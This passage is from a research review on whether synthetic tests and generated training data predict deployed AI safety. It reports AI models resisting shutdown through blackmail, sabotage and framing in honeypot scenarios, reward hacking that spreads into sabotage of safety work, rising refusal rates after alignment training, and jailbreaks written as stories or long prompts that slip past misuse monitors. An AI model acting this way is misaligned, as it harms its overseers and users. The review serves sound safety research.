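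| Weighted average ("attention") | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token for each of 20 sets of weights ("MultiMax") | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because it dilutes the evidence. Suppose a malicious request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.5, which raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

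Taking the highest score prevents dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. If one ordinary token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The windowed probe is a compromise, because a single stray token raises its score less.

Training on long prompts fixed the weighted-average probe about as well as a new design did, but increased training compute 22-fold. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly.

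Neither remedy helped as much with multi-turn attacks. The training data included only 41 of them, compared with 1,928 short attacks, and the windowed probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test. One older design missed just 5.4%, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Attacks rewritten as stories were even harder to detect, and the windowed probe missed 42.5% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, missed 20.7% of the same stories, so the problem isn't confined to probes.

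These results informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The tests were useful before release because the researchers had thought to include long prompts. With short prompts alone, the weighted-average and windowed probes would have looked nearly equal.

### A test that uses only generated data

A company may not know which change to include. Checkervarty's study, a preprint from October 2026 by a single independent researcher, looks for a measurement that the company could make before seeing any real traffic. It compares probes for three concepts:

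- **High-stakes:** the situation could lead to serious harm. The four evaluation sets come from McKenzie and colleagues, so the results are not fully independent of theirs.
- **Harmful:** following the assistant's reply could hurt a person. This also has four evaluation sets.
- **Instruction:** the reply does what the user asked. The six evaluation sets each contain a different failure, such as refusing a harmless request or answering an earlier question again.

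Together the fourteen sets have 6,462 conversations. In nine of them, every user message comes with one good and one bad reply, so a probe that recognised only the topic would score 0.5. Four language models generated the training data. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, mainly using the activations of Gemma-3-27B, and fitted a curve to the results:

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)<sup>−*k*</sup>).

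*A*(*n*) is the AUROC after training on *n* conversations, *L* is where the curve starts, *U* is the level it approaches, and *k* is its steepness. The half-gain size, *m*, is the number of conversations needed for half the improvement from *L* to *U*. If *L* is 0.5, *U* is 0.9 and *k* is 1, then 80 conversations give an AUROC of 0.82 when *m* is 20 and 0.63 when *m* is 160.

The median half-gain size was 22 conversations for both the high-stakes and harmful concepts, and 164 for instruction. The concept and the evaluation set explained 42–45% of the variation in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The generator, the probed model and the amount of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. Individual estimates are rough, and for a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for *m* spans more than a factor of ten.

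To test whether instruction needs more data simply because it has six evaluation sets instead of four, Checkervarty sorted the generated conversations into kinds, one for each evaluation set, and trained probes on one kind at a time. When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, the half-gain size was between 7 and 11 for all three concepts. When training mixed all the kinds, high-stakes probes needed hardly more data, because conversations of one kind helped with the others. For instruction, conversations of one kind did little for the others, and the half-gain size rose to 117.

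The transfer AUROC measures this directly. It is the score of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds from the same source. When the conversations are generated, this test is a small synthetic out-of-distribution benchmark, split by kind of conversation. Checkervarty then repeated the test, both training and scoring the probes on conversations from the existing datasets.

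| Concept | Half-gain size, same kind | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Transfer AUROC, generated | Transfer AUROC, existing datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 7 | 18 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | 11 | 117 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The three concepts rank in the same order in both columns, but the scores on generated data are much too high. For the instruction concept, a company with only generated data would expect a probe to do fairly well on a new kind of conversation, but on the existing datasets the probe was not much better than guessing.

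Checkervarty calls these conversations "real", but they include ToolACE, which is synthetic, and some of the bad replies in the instruction sets are template refusals or text from a language model. Testing on them shows whether a result carries over to data from independent sources, which is weaker evidence than a test in deployment.

### Whether the source or the kind matters more

Moving from generated conversations to existing ones usually changes the kind of conversation too. Checkervarty's appendices also make it possible to separate these two changes. Every probe in this table is scored on the evaluation sets, and only the training data differ.

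| Concept | Same kind, existing data | Same kind, generated data | Another kind, existing data | Another kind, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Harmful | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Instruction | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Changing the kind hurt probe performance more than changing the source for all three concepts. The exact differences are unreliable because the first two columns are levels that the fitted curves approach, while the last two are scores that probes reached. But the gaps are large, especially for "harmful" and "instruction".

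The last column also helps to explain why the generated transfer scores were too high. The probes trained on generated conversations scored 0.98, 0.86 and 0.80 on other kinds of generated conversation, but 0.80, 0.73 and 0.66 on the evaluation sets. For the harmful and instruction concepts, the evaluation-set scores were close to those of probes trained on existing data, so most of the excess came from testing on generated text rather than training on it.

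The published check depends on outside data more than it appears to, in two ways. Checkervarty used knowledge of how the evaluation sets were built to describe the kinds of conversation to the generators, whereas a company would have to guess which kinds its customers will have. The probes trained on generated data also stopped training when their score peaked on a separate sample from the same sources as the evaluation sets. A company without such a sample would have to use generated conversations to decide when to stop, and its scores might be different.

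The excess in the scores has a practical cost. Checkervarty offers a rule for how many times more data a mixture needs than a single kind does:

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*),

where *K* is the number of kinds and *T* is the transfer AUROC. If *T* is 1, one kind teaches the probe everything and *R* is 1. If *T* is 0.5, the kinds don't help one another at all and *R* equals *K*. For instruction, the generated score gives *R* = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0, but the median in the experiments was 6.3. A company that relied on the rule would generate about half the data it needed. With the existing datasets, the rule gives 5.1 and the measured value was 4.7.

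### Which rankings held

With only three concepts, an unrelated measure would put them in the right order one time in six. The ordering is more credible than that suggests because it also appeared in the learning curves and was broadly the same on three smaller models. But the transfer score didn't predict differences among the six instruction sets, where the rank correlation between transfer AUROC and half-gain size was 0.09 on generated data and −0.03 on existing data. A company could use the score to predict that instruction needs more data than high-stakes, but not which kinds of instruction failure need the most.

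The ranking of generators also changed with the number of training conversations and the concept being probed. With 80 conversations, instruction probes trained on data from Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.08 higher than those trained on data from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With 590, the probes trained on DeepSeek's data scored 0.05 higher. At that size, Llama's data produced the best high-stakes probes and the worst harmfulness probes.

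Rankings of monitors also changed with the test data. McKenzie and colleagues' probes beat every other monitor except a prompted Llama-3.3-70B on the Aya prompts, but lost to nearly all of them on the social media posts. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, one version of MultiMax missed 15.3% of short attacks, more than any other probe, but only 0.4% of long ones. Ranking the probes by short attacks missed would have underrated it at detecting long ones, though it also raised false alarms on 7.8% of long ordinary prompts.

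A synthetic test can support a ranking when the differences are large and the test includes the change that matters in deployment. The evidence that it can predict absolute scores is much weaker. Generated transfer scores were too high by 0.11 for the high-stakes and harmful categories and by 0.21 for instruction, so a company can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Adding a few real examples helps more. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 labelled conversations from the target datasets significantly improved their probes, and that the synthetic data remained useful even with 256.

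## Alignment training tested away from its own scenarios

Developers also use generated conversations to train the assistant. Suppose the customer service company finds that its assistant gives a false confirmation after 15% of failed bookings. The company generates several thousand conversations in which an assistant admits the failure, trains on them, and sees the rate on its benchmark fall to 1%. The assistant may have become more honest, or it may have learned only what to write after a failed booking. The benchmark can't show which happened, because it now resembles the training data. The company needs a second set of scenarios unlike the first, such as conversations where the assistant has misquoted the refund policy and a customer asks if it is sure.

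### Near-copies of the test and distant advice

Anthropic faced this problem with its Claude 4 models. In one honeypot scenario, a model working as an email agent learns that it is about to be shut down and finds evidence that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic. To look for a remedy, its researchers mostly trained versions of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often each one misbehaved in three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 was pretrained before these scenarios were published, so its pretraining data couldn't have included them.

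The researchers first trained the model on near-copies of the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts where the assistant resisted. In a second version, they told the model to think carefully about ethics and rules while it wrote its replies, then deleted that instruction before training. The assistant behaved the same way in both versions, but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons in the second.

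The "difficult advice" data are much further from the test. In these data, a user faces the dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automatic defences that act without human approval. The assistant only gives advice and has nothing to gain or lose.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
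|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The 28-fold gain in efficiency comes from comparing the last two rows. Anthropic concludes that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. The results fit that explanation, but the deleted instruction may have improved the replies in other ways.

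The advice data's difference from the test scenarios was not an advantage in itself. In the last step of making that data, Claude rewrote each reply to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values Claude should have. Training on data made without this step gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The researchers also used the honeypots to guide their choice of training data, even though the advice conversations contained none. They began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked it for relevant principles and scenarios. They also compared many variants of their datasets on the honeypots.

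Anthropic's automated alignment assessment was a more independent test and covers a broader range of failures. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour there, even with 85 million tokens, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The two methods had been practically equal on the honeypots. Anthropic warns that training on near-copies is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

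Something similar seems to have happened in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in size and in the rest of their training. Anthropic states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That score is an in-distribution result for Haiku 4.5, but it is evidence of generalisation for Opus 4.5, which did not train on the near-copies.

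### Chat training and agentic tests

Anthropic attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in its safety training. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety data were chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but the honeypots are agentic, meaning the model uses tools and takes several steps on its own.

Whether a task is chat or agentic is therefore a split dimension. A benchmark made up only of chats can miss a serious failure in agentic tasks, however many chats it contains and even if it holds out some topics, languages or lengths.

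*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives one reason why a model might behave differently in chat and in agentic tasks. The model may rely on what tends to satisfy users in ordinary chat, but when an agentic task resembles its reinforcement learning, it may reason explicitly about how a grader will score it. The paper therefore defines reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified distribution of inputs. This point is conceptual rather than measured, but it implies that no chat benchmark could establish how a model behaves as an agent.

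Anthropic tested part of its explanation by changing the chats it used for reinforcement learning, in which users make harmful requests and the model is rewarded for handling them well. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). They didn't change the user's message, and the tools were never useful. The model's behaviour in the honeypots still improved faster than with the original chats. The effect was small, and because the researchers made both changes together, the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed.

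The honeypots also differ from ordinary chats in ways unrelated to tools. The AI itself faces the dilemma, it has a strong goal, and somebody is about to replace it. The difficult-advice data contain no tool use, yet training on them almost eliminated the misbehaviour. The earlier safety data may therefore have lacked discussion of oversight and rule-breaking as much as they lacked tools. To learn which difference matters, a company would have to vary them one at a time, for instance by giving an assistant the same dilemma once as a question and once as a task.

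### Training on documents

Developers have also tried training models on documents about good behaviour during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on conversations. Anthropic trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

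Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied how training on documents about a model spec affects what a model learns later. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave. They wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The reason was affordability in one spec and American culture in the other. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The cheese conversations alone left the wider lesson underspecified, in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, and the documents determined which lesson each copy learned.

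Li and colleagues then applied the method to safety. They fine-tuned the model on single-turn chats, in which a user writes one message and the model answers it. In the test, the model acted as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. They call this test out-of-distribution because it involves tools and long documents, the model has to discover the opportunity to misbehave, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement.

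| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on chats | 5% | 7% |

The results are strong across a large change of format, but the subject changed much less. The spec for this experiment was about self-preservation, including how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. In the test, the model then faced a threat of termination. The results don't show whether the same training would prevent false booking confirmations.

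The methods' results on this test also converged as fine-tuning increased. After fine-tuning on up to 80,000 chats that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out whether the documents still help after heavy reasoning training.

Li and colleagues also examined Anthropic's claim about reasons. They lengthened a five-rule spec either by explaining the values behind the rules or by adding more detailed rules. Both versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this error fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with the extra rules.

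### Where the effect of documents faded

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging experiment. The researchers took a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and gave one copy about 340 million tokens of text about AIs that face a choice and behave well. A second copy received the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly, and a third received neither. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions, with no safety training. The researchers arranged their tests by distance from the documents:

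- **Nearby:** multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs. Some were the questions from which a generator had produced the documents, and others came from a textbook on AI safety.
- **Further away:** seven chat evaluations, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations.
- **Furthest:** agentic tasks that tempt a model to break rules secretly or to cheat on impossible coding problems.

The three copies ranked in the expected order on the nearby questions, and the differences were smaller on the textbook questions. The copy trained on bad examples behaved about as well as the copy trained on good examples on five of the seven chat evaluations, and better on a sixth. On the agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

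If the researchers had tested only the nearby questions, they would have concluded that the method works. On the blackmail scenario, the copy trained on good examples did better than the copy trained on bad ones, which agrees with Anthropic's result. But both did better than the copy with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misbehaviour may make the issue more salient to a model, whether or not the AIs in the text misbehave. A developer who tested only the copies with good examples and with no extra documents would attribute the whole improvement to the good examples.

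Differences in method could help explain why OpenAI's result differs from Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues found that the documents and the fine-tuning each had much less effect alone than together, and OpenAI left out the fine-tuning on good behaviour. OpenAI's documents also described fictional choices, while those of Li and colleagues explained the principles in a spec. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, though Li and colleagues needed only 41 million.

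Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested midtraining followed by fine-tuning in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can follow a charter of fairness rules, which never mention cost, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a different crew from the cheapest one, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

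They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, with cases where the AI chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, the two models knew the rules equally well and claimed about equally often to prefer rules to profit. A benchmark made up of questions about values would have missed the difference. Neither test involved tools, so what a model chooses can differ from what it says even without a move from chat to agentic work.

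The charter experiment also tested compliance with held-out rules. The documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning demonstrated only five. Fine-tuning alone was enough to teach those five. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of Python, compliance with held-out rules fell during fine-tuning.

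Baines and colleagues tested most conditions with a single training run, and a rule for allocating crews may be easier to remove than an objection to blackmail. Still, real training data are unlikely to be perfectly consistent. The customer service company's data might include a few hundred conversations in which staff confirmed a booking before checking it. These results suggest that the company should test the assistant's behaviour after all of its training, not just after the safety stage.

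### Rewarding good traits

Bad behaviour that a model learns in one setting can spread to very different ones. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study, models began attempting to sabotage safety work at about the same time as they learned to exploit flaws in how their training tasks were scored. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues cite this result in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* and ask whether good behaviour can spread in the same way.

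Researchers at OpenAI chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote difficult conversations for combinations of trait and domain, along with criteria for a good reply. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real, and the assistant should retract the claim instead of inventing a reference. These conversations made up 5% of the data for reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the criteria. A baseline model had the same amount of training on standard data alone.

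On new conversations of the same kind as those used in training, an in-distribution test, the model's average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, or about 20 percentage points. Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested the model on 53 evaluations that others had built independently, with different formats, subjects and graders. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

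They also ran two controls for subject overlap. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations. Another, trained only on health conversations, did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. This health-only model avoided cheating on impossible coding problems 40% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the baseline. These results are good evidence of transfer between subjects, and from chat to at least one coding task.

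Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% of replies across the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases where neither model refused, and found an average gain of 11 points over 20 evaluations. But seven of the evaluations tested the traits that had been trained. The average gain was about 20 points on those seven and 6 points on the other 13.

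The gains on two important failures almost disappeared in this comparison. The scheming score was 0.549 for the baseline and 0.551 for the trained model, and the score for deception in written reasoning fell by 0.003. The score for deceptive tool use rose from 0.05 to 0.12 out of 1, so most of the problem remained. Excluding refusals may discard some real improvement, since a refusal can be the right response to a dangerous request. But an assistant that refuses to discuss a failed booking is of little use to the customer service company.

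### When models write both the training data and the test

In all of these studies, language models wrote much of the training data, and most of the tests were artificial too. The training data and tests may therefore share features that real conversations lack. According to Anthropic's instructions to its data generator, for example, generated users often introduced themselves by name, gave more background than a real person would, and wrote long, well-organised messages. The instructions for generating documents also banned overused names, including Chen and Sarah. A model trained on such text might learn to behave well when a message has these features, and so improve more on generated tests than in real use.

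In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, the effect was largest on the questions used to create the training documents, smaller on questions from a textbook, and mostly absent elsewhere. Shared authorship would produce this pattern, but the questions' subject and format changed along with their source, so style is only one possible explanation.

Several controls show that shared style alone does not produce transfer and that the content of the lesson made the difference. Claude wrote the near-copies of the honeypots, which were closer to the test than any other data, but the first version lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Claude also wrote the advice data both before and after the final rewriting step, but the results were 19% with the earlier version and 1% with the later one. Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good traits.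 The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven.

These controls don't show whether a model applies the lesson to text that no language model wrote. A model could learn honesty from the content of generated conversations and still be honest mainly in conversations that resemble them. When Anthropic's researchers also tried skipping the step that made users' messages more realistic, misbehaviour in the honeypots rose only from about 1% to 2%, which was within the margin of error. This may be because realism doesn't matter, or because an invented test can't reveal its benefits.

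Anthropic responds to doubts about generalisation mainly by making its tests less similar to its training. It argues that a method which works despite a large difference between the two is more likely to work in untested situations, but it acknowledges that its tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues address overlap more directly. They accept that a test of honesty in medicine and a test of cheating in code may depend on the same underlying tendency, and say this is part of their hypothesis. If a few broad traits govern many kinds of behaviour, training those traits should improve results on many evaluations at once. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the number of evaluations less impressive, since tests of the same few traits are not independent.

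Their other reply is that 16 of the 53 evaluations draw on privacy-protected data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain may be smaller because part of the improvement depends on artificial text, because the evaluations based on real data cover different failures, or because the baseline had less room to improve on them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need prompts on the same subjects and failures, half from users and half from a generator.

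## Whether different benchmarks rank models alike

A company that only has to choose between models can use a benchmark that gets their failure rates wrong, as long as it ranks them correctly. To test whether a synthetic benchmark does this, researchers score many models on it and on a natural one, then check whether the same models score best on both.

### Comparing two rankings

Suppose five models give false booking confirmations at these rates:

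| Model | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.3% |
| B | 5% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 0.9% |
| D | 14% | 0.4% |
| E | 20% | 1.1% |

Five models make ten pairs. The two columns rank eight of these pairs in the same order and two, A and B, and C and D, in opposite orders. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

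Spearman's rank correlation for *n* models is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four of the five models differ by one place between the two tests, so it equals 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's rank correlation is 0.6 for the same data, so readers need to know which measure a study used. Kendall's is easier to interpret. A value of 0.6 means that a randomly chosen pair of models has an 80% chance of being in the same order on both tests. With only five models, though, chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 12% of the time.

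Other studies use Pearson's correlation, *r*, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. Its square, *R*², is the share of the variation that the line explains.

### Synthetic corruptions and natural photographs

The method comes from image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. These included seven natural shifts, one of which was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had gathered by repeating the original procedure. The synthetic shifts included adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to fool a classifier, and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and artificial fog.

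A classifier that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unfamiliar ones too. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate this general advantage from robustness. They took the models with no special robustness training and fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy under a shift from accuracy on the ordinary test. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

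ρ(*f*) = acc<sub>shifted</sub>(*f*) − β(acc<sub>ordinary</sub>(*f*)).

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If the curve predicts 70% for the first and 78% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −2 points. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted photographs, but the first has higher effective robustness.

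Effective robustness on synthetic tests was a weak predictor of effective robustness on natural ones. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Some individual corruptions, including blur and brightness, were better predictors for certain natural shifts than the average across corruptions. But training on blurred or brightened images did not give models substantial effective robustness on those shifts, so a test that helps rank models may not show how to improve them. More diverse training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work.

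Effective robustness can also mislead a buyer. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of similar video frames, but for the ResNet-50 architecture, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points.

The way researchers collect a test set can also distort comparisons. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Weaker classifiers scored near chance on it, while among stronger ones each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. A safety benchmark made of scenarios that one assistant handled badly could likewise exaggerate some differences between models and hide others.

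### Choosing better corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a better selection of corruptions would better predict robustness to natural shifts. They started with 40 corruptions and measured the overlap between each pair, meaning how much training on one made a model robust to the other. They then grouped the corruptions into six categories with similar patterns of overlap, such as blurs, changes in lighting and colour distortions.

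Next they assembled random benchmarks from these categories, 1,000 for each design, and compared them with five natural test sets on 21 models:

| Corruptions in the benchmark | Categories covered | Average correlation with natural sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.75 |

Two established corruption benchmarks averaged 0.70 and 0.65. When Laugros and colleagues overrepresented some categories in the 12-corruption design, the average fell from 0.74 to as little as 0.68. This suggests that the customer service company would improve its benchmark more by adding a new kind of tool failure than by adding another version of one it already has.

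The new design did worse than the two established benchmarks on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with their 0.86 and 0.92. All three figures are far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found on the same photographs, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop expected from a model's ordinary accuracy. They report that their models had comparable ordinary accuracy, but some of the agreement may still come from better classifiers losing less accuracy on every kind of shift.

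### Accuracy on the line

The trend that Taori and colleagues subtracted was close to a straight line for many shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on unfamiliar images against their accuracy on familiar ones, with both axes rescaled. The linear fit had an *R*² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but seldom off it.

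The rescaling uses Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. Two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so that movement hardly matters. What remains is

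Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>shifted</sub>) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>ordinary</sub>).

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original distribution falls to about 82% on the shifted one, and one with 99% falls to about 95%. Every model gets worse, but their ranking stays the same. Ben-David and colleagues' bound can't predict that the ranking will hold, because it limits only how much a model's accuracy can differ between the two distributions.

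The derivation requires that nobody chose the shift with the models in mind. An adversary who knows the classifiers can pick a direction that hurts some of them much more than others. People who search for jailbreaks do something similar, so we have less reason to expect results to fall on a line under deliberate attacks than under ordinary changes in traffic.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions among shifts that were not designed to fool a model. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on slides from a new hospital. When random noise was added to small photographs, *R*² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

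### When the line breaks

Later work shows that the relationship can reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the right answer. They also added random errors to the labels. Among models that memorised the wrong labels, higher accuracy on familiar images went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when training stopped before the models memorised the wrong labels.

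This happens because a model can memorise a wrong label only by using details irrelevant to the task, and those details change in the new setting. In a simpler experiment, more data made the problem worse, since a fixed error rate produces more wrong labels to memorise. Language models label much of the data for safety monitors and make mistakes, so wrong labels, one of the two conditions, are probably common there.

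A second problem is that a monitor with a higher average can be worse for some users. Suppose 80% of the company's conversations come from travellers and 20% from travel agents. One monitor is right on 80% of the travellers' conversations and 60% of the agents', for 76% overall. Another is right on 90% and 40%, which gives it a higher overall score of 80% even though it is much worse for travel agents.

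In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The subsets they found sometimes contained more than half of the unfamiliar examples. In chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. A search for examples that good models get wrong will always find some, so the size of these subsets matters more than their existence. Salaudeen and colleagues also report that the examples in them share recognisable features.

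*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that out-of-distribution accuracy often correlates with ordinary accuracy because the test sets leave out the shifts that would cause models relying on shortcuts to fail. If so, a benchmark that agrees closely with ordinary accuracy may not test robustness at all.

Benchmarks that contain shortcuts, or spurious correlations, also rank training methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and recommends using the benchmark that most resembles the problem at hand. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, and found that they fail when a strong shortcut links the groups in the data to the answers. Without that link, the average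 rank correlations between their predictions and true accuracy were between 0.64 and 0.79.

### Six language models and eighteen splits

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) applied the method to language in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*. They compared 18 splits of four datasets that test whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. Two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, are synthetic. SCAN uses navigation commands, and in COGS the model turns generated English sentences into logical formulas. In the other two, GeoQuery and Spider, the model turns questions written by people into database queries.

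They measure concurrence, the correlation between the same models' scores on two splits, using Kendall's formula. The last column shows this correlation converted to the share of model pairs that the two splits put in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Splits compared | Average concurrence | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| A split with itself, after retraining | 0.76 | 88% |
| Natural with natural | 0.54 | 77% |
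| Synthetic with synthetic | 0.22 | 61% |
| Synthetic with natural | 0.19 | 60% |

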